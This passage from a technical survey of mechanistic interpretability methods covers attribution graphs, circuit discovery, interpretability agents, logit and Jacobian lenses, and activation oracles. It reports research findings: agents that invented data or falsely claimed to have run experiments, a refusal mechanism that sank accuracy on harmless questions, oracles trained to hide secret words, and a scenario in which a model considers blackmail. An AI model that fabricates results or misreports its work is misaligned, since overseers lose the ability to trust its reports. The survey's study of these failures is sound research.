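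The graph also contained what the team calls lookup table features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Some intermediate step of this kind is necessary. Suppose a feature should respond to all pairs that add up to 5 and only those pairs, and its input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. To respond to 1+4 and 2+3, its input must be positive for both, so those two inputs have a positive total. The inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 contain the same four amounts and so have the same total, which means at least one of them is positive and the feature also responds to a wrong pair.

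Suppressing the final-digit features weakened the rest of that path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the reverse test also came out as expected. Suppressing the "6" feature made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the "9" feature gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. The interventions support two separate paths, but the graph does not predict exactly which wrong answer each one will produce.

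### Why a head looked where it did

Attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, so they leave out why the model attends to a particular token. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" straight to the output. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write that this explains nothing useful, because the interesting question is why the model attended to "Sally". They say this omission makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts.

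Their repair uses the fact that an attention score is the product of a query and a key. They describe the stream at both positions as a sum of features. If feature $m$ has activation $f_m$ at the position the head attends from, and feature $n$ has activation $g_n$ at the position it attends to, the score becomes

$$s = \sum_m \sum_n f_m\, g_n \left(v_m^\top\, W_{QK}\, v_n\right) + \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

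where $v_m$ and $v_n$ are the features' directions. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the number in brackets is 0.5, that pair adds 3 to the score. Listing the largest pairs shows which combinations of features attract the head's attention.

This is useful only if researchers know which heads carried an edge. A cross-layer graph makes that hard to work out, because the possible routes through the heads multiply with each layer between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders on the stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They could then split an edge's attention part among the heads:

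$$\sum_h f_s f_t \left(v_t^\top\, W_{OV}^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

Here $A^h_{ts}$ is head $h$'s attention from the target's position to the source's. The disadvantage is that effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt being studied.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new method found both halves of an induction circuit, though they are less general than in the textbook version. The heads that copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally" connect first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", instead of attending to whatever token comes before. The later heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the keys of the heads that mattered, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to alter 3% to 10% of the heads to get this effect, apparently because other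 heads compensated. When they froze the remaining attention patterns, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

In another prompt, the team asked the model whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to work out a banana's colour and compare that with the one stated, but found no clear sign that it did. Instead, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped the model check that 18+5=23, again with no clear sign that it computed the sum first. The team hadn't been looking for this mechanism, though the idea wasn't entirely new, since earlier work on open models had found heads that check consistency.

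The labels describe what heads do on these prompts, and Kamath and colleagues expect the same heads to do other things on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for investigating how individual heads behave.

Some explanations are also incomplete. Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War by attending to an option with an active "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. But when the team tried to trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, error nodes hid most of the inputs that came from other tokens.

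Tokens compete for a head's attention, and the method also does not automatically show which tokens received less attention and why. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, explained one such case. They gave Haiku 129 questions with two options each. It answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% when the user first said they would do something harmful with the answer. Features that detect harm in the prompt interacted with "refusal" features in the queries, which reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

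### Transcoders for queries and keys

Kamath and colleagues explain attention with features trained to describe the whole stream. *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary* instead trains features specifically to reproduce attention. Its dictionaries are trained on the parts of queries and keys that most affect the attention pattern. Rebuilding every query and key as accurately as possible would use capacity on differences that have no effect, because many of the differences between attention scores are among low scores, which the softmax turns into weights near zero.

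nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses query-key transcoders in an attempt to replace all of GPT-2's heads and MLP layers with features. Two transcoders read the stream at each layer, one to reconstruct the queries and one to reconstruct the keys. For one head, the reconstructed query at position $i$, the key at position $j$ and their score are

$$\hat{q}_i = b^Q + \sum_m f_m u_m^Q, \qquad \hat{k}_j = b^K + \sum_n g_n u_n^K, \qquad \hat{s}_{ij} = \frac{\hat{q}_i \cdot \hat{k}_j}{8}$$

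Each $u$ is the vector a feature contributes to that head, the $b$ terms are constants, and 8 is the square root of the head's 64 dimensions. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, so only a few hundred pairs can contribute to any one score. A third transcoder replaces the value circuit, and a fourth replaces the MLP. Researchers can then compute the attention pattern from the features instead of copying it from the original model.

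OpenMOSS has built another full replacement of this kind. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of models, offers OpenMOSS's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs show attention as separate nodes and list the feature pairs that produced it. Each of these designs fills the gap in the explanation with another learned approximation, which adds another source of error.

Researchers can also study attention without such a dictionary. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the small sets of directions that tokens write and heads read when one token attends to another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for a few interpretable directions that queries and keys share.

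### A replication on a known mechanism

Most of the Haiku cases have no established explanation to compare with. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire therefore tested the method on GPT-2 small as it completed "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress years before the start year and promote years after it.

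The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, about 79 of which were active at a time. The replacement model built from it reached 59% token accuracy. They built a graph for the prompt about 1711, took the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely answers, and tested these features on all the other start years.

They found relevant features, including some that respond just before the largest number in a list, whether the numbers are dates or prices. They also found features for odd and even numbers, which surprised them. But the match with the known circuit was loose. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" promotes high numbers in much the same way whatever the start year, so it will promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature works only for start years from 6 to 14, a much narrower range than the neurons in the earlier study respond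 to.

The replication is therefore good evidence that the method finds relevant parts, but weaker evidence that it recovers how they work together. The transcoder may have divided one general comparison into many narrow ones, and a graph for 1711 would show only the ones that cover 1711. The earlier study chose its neurons using many prompts, which may also explain some of the difference.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to get beyond single prompts by combining virtual weights with statistics on which features are active together. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts, their adjusted weight is

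$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\mathbb{E}[f_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

It is zero for two features that are never active together, even if the virtual weight between them is large. In the 18-layer model, it removed many meaningless connections to a feature for naming games, but it also made some extremely small weights look important. It does not handle inhibition well.

### How far the replacement resembles the original

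A graph describes the replacement model, so by itself it is only a hypothesis about the original. We should expect some of these hypotheses to be wrong, because the training loss could lead cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) cites a critique of this problem titled "Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits".

Suppose a model turns "Louvre" into "Paris" in layer 5, and "Paris" into "France" in layer 12. An accurate transcoder would use two features, one for each step. But a single feature in layer 5 could reproduce both outputs equally well by writing "Paris" to layer 5's output and "France" to layer 12's. If the features are strongly active, this would reduce the penalty from about $2\lambda$ to about $\lambda$. The graph would then show "Louvre" leading directly to "France", although the original model goes through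 "Paris".

This incentive produces too few steps, so it is unlikely to have created the "Texas" step in the Dallas graph. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is harder to trust because the incentive may have produced it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge a different risk, that a chain of effects in the graph may not exist in the original model. The swap that changed the answer to Sacramento is good evidence that the "Texas" step does exist there, and the matching neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues found in another model adds some support.

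Neurons can also serve as the nodes of an attribution graph, which avoids studying what Tigges and colleagues call "a learned proxy". *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how much of a graph's influence flows through readable nodes instead of error terms. Using every neuron gives a perfect score of 1, but the graph is then far too big to read. When only about 10 to 100 units were active per token, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons and another did not. Transcoders may be worth the risk of studying a proxy when a graph has to be small, provided researchers test the main findings in the original model.

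The published cases are also more favourable than most. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the explanations covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from fully decomposing models into components to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. His reasons include the need to monitor current models and investigate their misbehaviour, so the change does not necessarily reflect a judgement about attribution graphs.

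## Searching without choosing the behaviour first

An attribution graph can reveal an unexpected mechanism, as it did for rhyming. But a person still has to pick the prompt and the token to explain, so nobody will graph a behaviour they don't suspect exists. Researchers have tried to automate this choice by grouping texts that a model seems to process in the same way, then extracting a circuit for each group.

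### Thousands of circuits, two of them annotated

Marks and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind for Pythia-70M. It has three steps:

1. Take passages from a large collection of text and keep those where the model confidently predicts the correct next token. Depending on the experiment, the model had to give that token a probability of at least 74% or 90%.
2. Describe each passage by a vector of internal quantities, such as the model's activations or the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights, and group passages with similar vectors.
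3. Extract a circuit of SAE features for each group.

The gradient shows how each weight should change to improve the prediction, so two passages with similar gradients probably depend on the same weights. This version handled 100,000 passages, compared with 8,192 for the others.

Nobody has written corrupted prompts for these groups, so the third step estimates what would happen if a feature's activation $f$ were zero. For a passage $x$ with next token $y$, the effect of the feature is

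$$\ln P(y \mid x) - \ln P(y \mid x,\, f = 0)$$

If zeroing the feature cuts the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.45, its effect is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The pipeline produced thousands of circuits. The team put them online without labels and published full annotations for two.

In the first annotated group, the model continues numbered lists such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". Some features advance many different numbers and letters by one. Others respond only to a specific repetition, such as the return of a word that came before "3". Both kinds feed a feature in layer 5 that turns 3 into 4 in lists like this. In the second group, the model predicts "to". One mechanism handles words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and a largely separate one handles cases where an object comes before "to", as in "They asked us to".

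Researchers already knew about succession and induction, so the first circuit mainly adds detail. The second is a better, though modest, example of discovery, since nobody had asked how the model predicts "to". These two circuits are also weak evidence about the others, and Marks and colleagues describe evaluating them as an open problem.

The pipeline's first step discards passages where the model is wrong or unsure, so the pipeline can't explain why a model makes a particular kind of mistake. Each passage ends in a single predicted token, so a behaviour that extends over a whole answer would appear in fragments at best.

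The same team also showed that reading a feature circuit can expose cues a model should not be using. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They examined the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the task and removed them. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The method doesn't require knowing the unwanted cue in advance, although here the team had built it into the training data.

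Feature circuits can be hard to interpret even when every feature has a clear label. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a path in GPT-2 small from a feature for eating to a later one for hunger, and calls it anti-causal because people get hungry before they eat. The path may not be an error, since a mention of a meal is a reasonable clue that somebody was hungry. The circuits also contain spurious correlations, which are a more serious problem.

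### One behaviour, several mechanisms

Someone had to read the two annotated circuits to see that each combined several mechanisms. Faithfulness scores would not have revealed this, as Rai and colleagues showed by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of them.

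In Llama-3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, so the two tasks need different parts of the model. Yet a search on a mix of prompts from both tasks returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, where the circuit found for entity binding alone scored only 0.60. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 98% also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits.

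Their remedy, which they call data-driven circuit discovery, splits the prompts into groups before the search. Despite its name, it does not choose the behaviour. A researcher still supplies the task's prompts, the corrupted versions and the metric. The procedure is then:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, using EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
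3. Compress each set to 20 numbers and group the prompts whose numbers are similar.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

When the dataset mixed two tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. Separating mechanisms within one task is harder. The team tried it on their 136 pairs of hand-written task variants. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit had worked on the other.

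These seven pairs are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Between 87% and 100% of their prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups showed a separation in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping.

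So far, the method has mainly recovered the sharpest differences that the hand-written variants had already revealed. The team also helped it by setting the number of groups to the number of variants. When the procedure set the number automatically, it split these smaller datasets into too many groups.

### Counting what a search misses

Neither method shows how many mechanisms it has missed. A search can be tested on circuits that people have already worked out. For six behaviours it was not trained on, Khadka's search network recovered 42 of the 44 components earlier researchers had named. But its circuits had 480 to 1,175 edges among the 158 nodes of GPT-2 small, and circuits that large may include many components by chance. The published circuits can also be incomplete, as Wang and colleagues found with their own.

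Researchers can check a search against a more certain answer when they have planted the circuit themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights. Steps that treat each token separately become MLP layers, and steps that combine tokens become attention heads. One program, which Miller and colleagues also used, calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". Given "xacx", an MLP layer marks the characters 1, 0, 0, 1. A head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The circuit includes both the MLP layer and the head, so a search that returns only the head is incomplete.

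Miller and colleagues found that search algorithms can recover a compiled circuit perfectly. However, compiled models are unlike trained ones. In a compiled model, each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition, and most weights are zero.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to contain the compiled circuits. They matched each part $V$ of the compiled model $H$ to a part $V'$ of the new model $L$ and minimised

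$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\left(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; L_{V' \leftarrow s}(b)\right)$$

Here $H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the compiled model's output on input $b$ when part $V$ has the activation it would have on input $s$. Suppose $b$ is "xax", $s$ is "aaa" and $V$ is the MLP layer that marks each "x". The patched marks are all 0, so the compiled model outputs 0 at every position, and training pushes the new model to do the same. A further term patches the parts outside the circuit and penalises any wrong output that results. Without this term, those parts could help compute the output.

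On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly outperformed a method that learns which nodes to keep. EAP-IG was a strong competitor, but plain EAP did poorly, although it had done better than ACDC on two of three tasks in the earlier comparison on hand-found circuits. Either the hand-found circuits or the planted ones may be a misleading standard.

There are good reasons to doubt the planted circuits. Each InterpBench model performs only one task, with too few features to show superposition, although Gupta and colleagues found that these models respond to ablation more like ordinarily trained transformers than compiled models do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled models often have more layers than they need, and says only that the InterpBench models "are claimed to be more realistic".

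Every planted circuit also implements a program that a person, or in most cases GPT-4, could write. A search could recover all of these circuits and still miss a mechanism that no programmer would think of. Researchers run each search on the task they trained the model to perform, so these tests measure whether the search misses parts of a circuit, but not whether it misses behaviours.

### What AI agents have found

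AI agents could help interpret the thousands of circuits that Marks and colleagues left unlabelled. These agents are language models that plan experiments, write and run code, and revise their hypotheses. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 planted circuits from InterpBench, with 163 components in total. People supplied the circuit and examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, the agent examined activations, proposed a role and designed an intervention to test it, with up to three attempts.

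The agent then assigned each component one of five roles and described the whole task. The team also tried three of the models on a natural circuit, a set of ten components that Llama-3 8B uses to add three numbers:

| Model behind the agent | Planted: correct roles | Planted: correct task descriptions | Natural: correct descriptions, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 |
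| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | not tested |

Always choosing the most common role would have been right 44% of the time. Gemini described the planted tasks best but did worst on the natural circuit, where it often treated signals that only correlate with the answer as causes of it. This suggests that success on planted circuits may not carry over to natural ones, though one natural circuit is limited evidence.

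An agent can describe a circuit's task correctly without studying the circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the planted circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as the agent that followed the procedure. However, it ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

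Memory can also help an agent appear to rediscover a circuit. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of six published circuits. Over 6,382 tool calls, it did not consistently outperform the same model given a fixed set of results and asked once. The model could list the heads in the name-choosing circuit, and their roles, without running any experiments. Its accuracy fell substantially when the team scrambled most of the experimental results, so it did not rely only on memory.

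The same study produced a small new finding about a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. The agent's experiments did not consistently support that label, which prompted the human researchers to check 150 samples of ordinary text. They found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, and corrected the label.

A new circuit would have no published answer to check against. Haklay and colleagues propose swapping the weights of two heads that supposedly do the same job. If they do, the model's output should barely change. They used the size of these changes to score groupings of heads on a scale from −1 to 1. For the name task in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28.

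Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes more open-ended work from 2025. Researchers gave an agent the DNA model Evo 2 and asked it to find interesting SAE features. The agent found one for ribosomal RNA that Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported. In another trial, it unexpectedly found a direction that researchers could use to prune an image model's weights and reduce unwanted memorisation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also uses agents to find and explain features rather than circuits. None of these agents found a circuit for a behaviour that nobody had specified.

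Agents' reports also need checking. Goodfire found that its agents sometimes invented data when a bug blocked them, presented weak results as successes or mistook errors for breakthroughs. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they had not. According to Goodfire, the need for human checking is now the main limit on scaling up experiments by agents. If agents labelled thousands of circuits, people would still have to check the labels.

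## Reading activations as words and sentences

Inspection methods turn the activation at one layer and token position into something a person can read. They don't search for parts, so nobody has to define a task or write corrupted prompts first. A lens turns the activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. An activation decoder, which is itself a language model, describes the activation or answers questions about it in sentences. Lenses take little compute but are mostly limited to single tokens. Decoders can express more complicated ideas, but their output often contains made-up claims.

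### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the last layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. Geva and colleagues read activations this way when they found "Marvel" and "Avenger" in the activation for "Iron Man". The method needs no training, but it assumes that every layer represents a concept in the same direction as the last layer. This is roughly true near the end of a model but often false in earlier layers, and the logit lens then lists unrelated word fragments.

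The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, made of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the result matches the full model's next-token probabilities. The tuned lens therefore predicts the model's output well from any depth, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to see the steps before the answer.

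### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens based on cause and effect. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also multiplies the activation by a matrix:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L(j)}{\partial h_\ell(i)}\right]$$

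Here $h_\ell(i)$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the last layer. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table in which each entry gives the change in one number of the final stream per unit of change in one number of the stream at layer $\ell$. The team averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens and over every pair of positions with $j \ge i$. The average shows what an activation tends to make the model output, at the same position or later, in text of any kind, whereas a Jacobian from a single prompt would show how the activation affects that particular text.

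A small example shows why the three readings differ. Suppose the stream has three dimensions, and the last layer's three numbers are the scores of "general", "spider" and "8". An earlier layer represents a spider as (1, 0, 0), which the logit lens reads as "general". Suppose also that, over many texts, raising the first number by 1 at that layer raises the final score of "spider" by 0.6 and that of "8" by 0.1. The first column of $J_\ell$ is then (0, 0.6, 0.1), and the J-lens ranks "spider" first. The tuned lens is trained only to predict the right next token, so it can rank "8" first if the rest of a real activation indicates that a number of legs should come next.

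Real readings follow this pattern. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works out that the planet in a prompt is Mars, then completes the prompt with "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively deeper layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" in lower ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. In the earliest layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

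An outside trial found a smaller gap between the J-lens and the logit lens. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tested both on a 34-layer Gemma model with the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" ranked first in the J-lens at layers 22 to 24. In the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26, shortly before "eight".

### Testing the words

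A word on a list might have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging one concept for another inside the model. Each token has its own J-lens direction, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. If $V$ holds the directions for two tokens, the swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

where $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, measures how far the activation extends along each direction, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and nothing else in it changes.

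Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the team replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations, it answered "6". Neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. The team repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The swap produced the answer that fits the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

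Swaps of an intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6", so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. If swapping "spider" changed the answer directly, because its direction also contained a little of "8", both kinds of swap should work at the same depths.

The J-lens showed two consecutive intermediate steps that Opus 4.5 did not write out. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model correctly answered 49. At the last token, 21 topped the J-lens list first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers. This matches the order of the calculation, and in separate patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer.

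Swaps were less reliable in a broader test. The team swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for different facts about them, such as a country's capital or language. The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction, so the model may have represented it in some other way.

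The lens also captures only a small part of an activation. For 90 two-step prompts, the team built a representation of the unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the concept. They then split this representation into the part that 25 J-lens directions could reproduce, typically 10% to 15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when the team held the concept's J-lens directions at their normal values. The part the lens captures therefore matters a great deal for this kind of reasoning, though some routine tasks, such as continuing a passage in its own language, do not depend on it.

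On all six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens recovered the concept more often than the other two lenses, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. This test is easier than discovering an unknown concept, because the team knew which word to look for and counted it as recovered if it appeared near the top of the list at any layer. Someone without that knowledge would have to pick the important word out of dozens of lists.

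### Noise and concepts longer than a token

The J-lens's lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model, and even in the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes could not interpret them. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates these concepts. *J-Space* adds that the vocabulary is full of near-duplicates, fragments and ambiguous words, and that the lens can entirely miss anything the model represents in a form not ready to be put into words.

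Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, reduce the noise with a version called the J++ lens. The original J-lens gives every position in the sample equal weight, although some positions have very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also replaces the backward-pass rule with one from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer. In early tests, it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. The filter could hinder discovery, since a token that looks out of place is sometimes the interesting one.

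None of this solves the problem of concepts that take several tokens. In a scenario where an AI system considers blackmail, the J-lens could show only "black". Gurnee and colleagues offer two extensions, the template lens and the oracle lens. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that stop just before the word would appear, and the word's direction comes from the average activation at that point. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping Tchaikovsky's direction for Beethoven's changed its answer from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The oracle lens trains two further models to describe an activation in short phrases. When a user mentioned a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic".

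An alternative that needs less compute starts from a concept's first token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete each one, so that "black" can become "black hole". It then runs the model on a standard text containing each candidate, derives a direction for the candidate and compares that direction with the original activation. On 2,400 prompts in each of five models, the right concept ranked in the top ten 36.6% of the time when the method started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the comparison ranked it in the top ten at least 80% of the time, so the main difficulty is proposing it. The prompt is also in the model's context when it proposes candidates,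 so some of them may come from the text.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Near the start of the oracle's own processing, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the stream $h_i$ at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

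$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Their training set has about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions given to the model, such as an order to talk like a pirate; yes-or-no questions about a text; and requests for up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after the activations.

Some tests used information that existed only in a fine-tuned model's weights. In one, 20 copies of a Gemma model each gave hints about a different secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. It named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time in open models and 35% in Claude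 3.5 Haiku. These scores are low, but the oracle could not have read the answers in the prompt.

On ordinary text, a correct answer is weaker evidence. An oracle trained to recover nearby tokens may reconstruct the passage and then answer from it, as any reader could. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple rewording could shift their own oracles' scores by 10% (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

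*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites work by Jakkli and colleagues in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too vague to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes this vagueness to training questions whose answers are often missing from the activations, which teaches the oracle to guess. It instead splits a model's written reasoning in two and trains the oracle to answer questions about the second part using only activations from the first. A language model writes these questions so that they can plausibly be answered from the first part.

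### Confidence and blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often answers even when it has little evidence. Torrielli and colleagues tested ways to tell good answers from bad ones, using four oracles and the secret-word game. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not help. In one case, an oracle gave 100% to both the correct word and a wrong one. They then sampled 20 answers and used the share that agreed as the confidence, which gave 75% for the correct word and 10% for the wrong one. This was the best calibrated of the methods that worked on free-text answers.

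Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly raised accuracy on every oracle and separated right answers from wrong ones most clearly. However, this method requires a list of possible answers, which a researcher looking for something unknown does not have. Checking whether samples agree is more useful for discovery, but it cannot expose an error that the oracle makes every time.

Oracles can make such consistent errors. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. One might expect that oracle to be especially good at finding the copy's word. The table shows how often different oracles named it, for copies that the researchers had trained only on the game and that were willing to give hints:

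| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| Original model, with nothing to hide | 94% |
| Copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| Copy hiding the same word | 35% |

A simple classifier could still find the word in the oracle's activations, so the oracle had learned not to report it. With copies trained to refuse questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the differences between oracles were smaller. The remedy is to use an oracle trained on the original model, or at least to compare several oracles, because one oracle's failure to report a concept is poor evidence that the concept is absent.

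### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's training data need questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs only activations once training is under way. It consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise

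$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. They report success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

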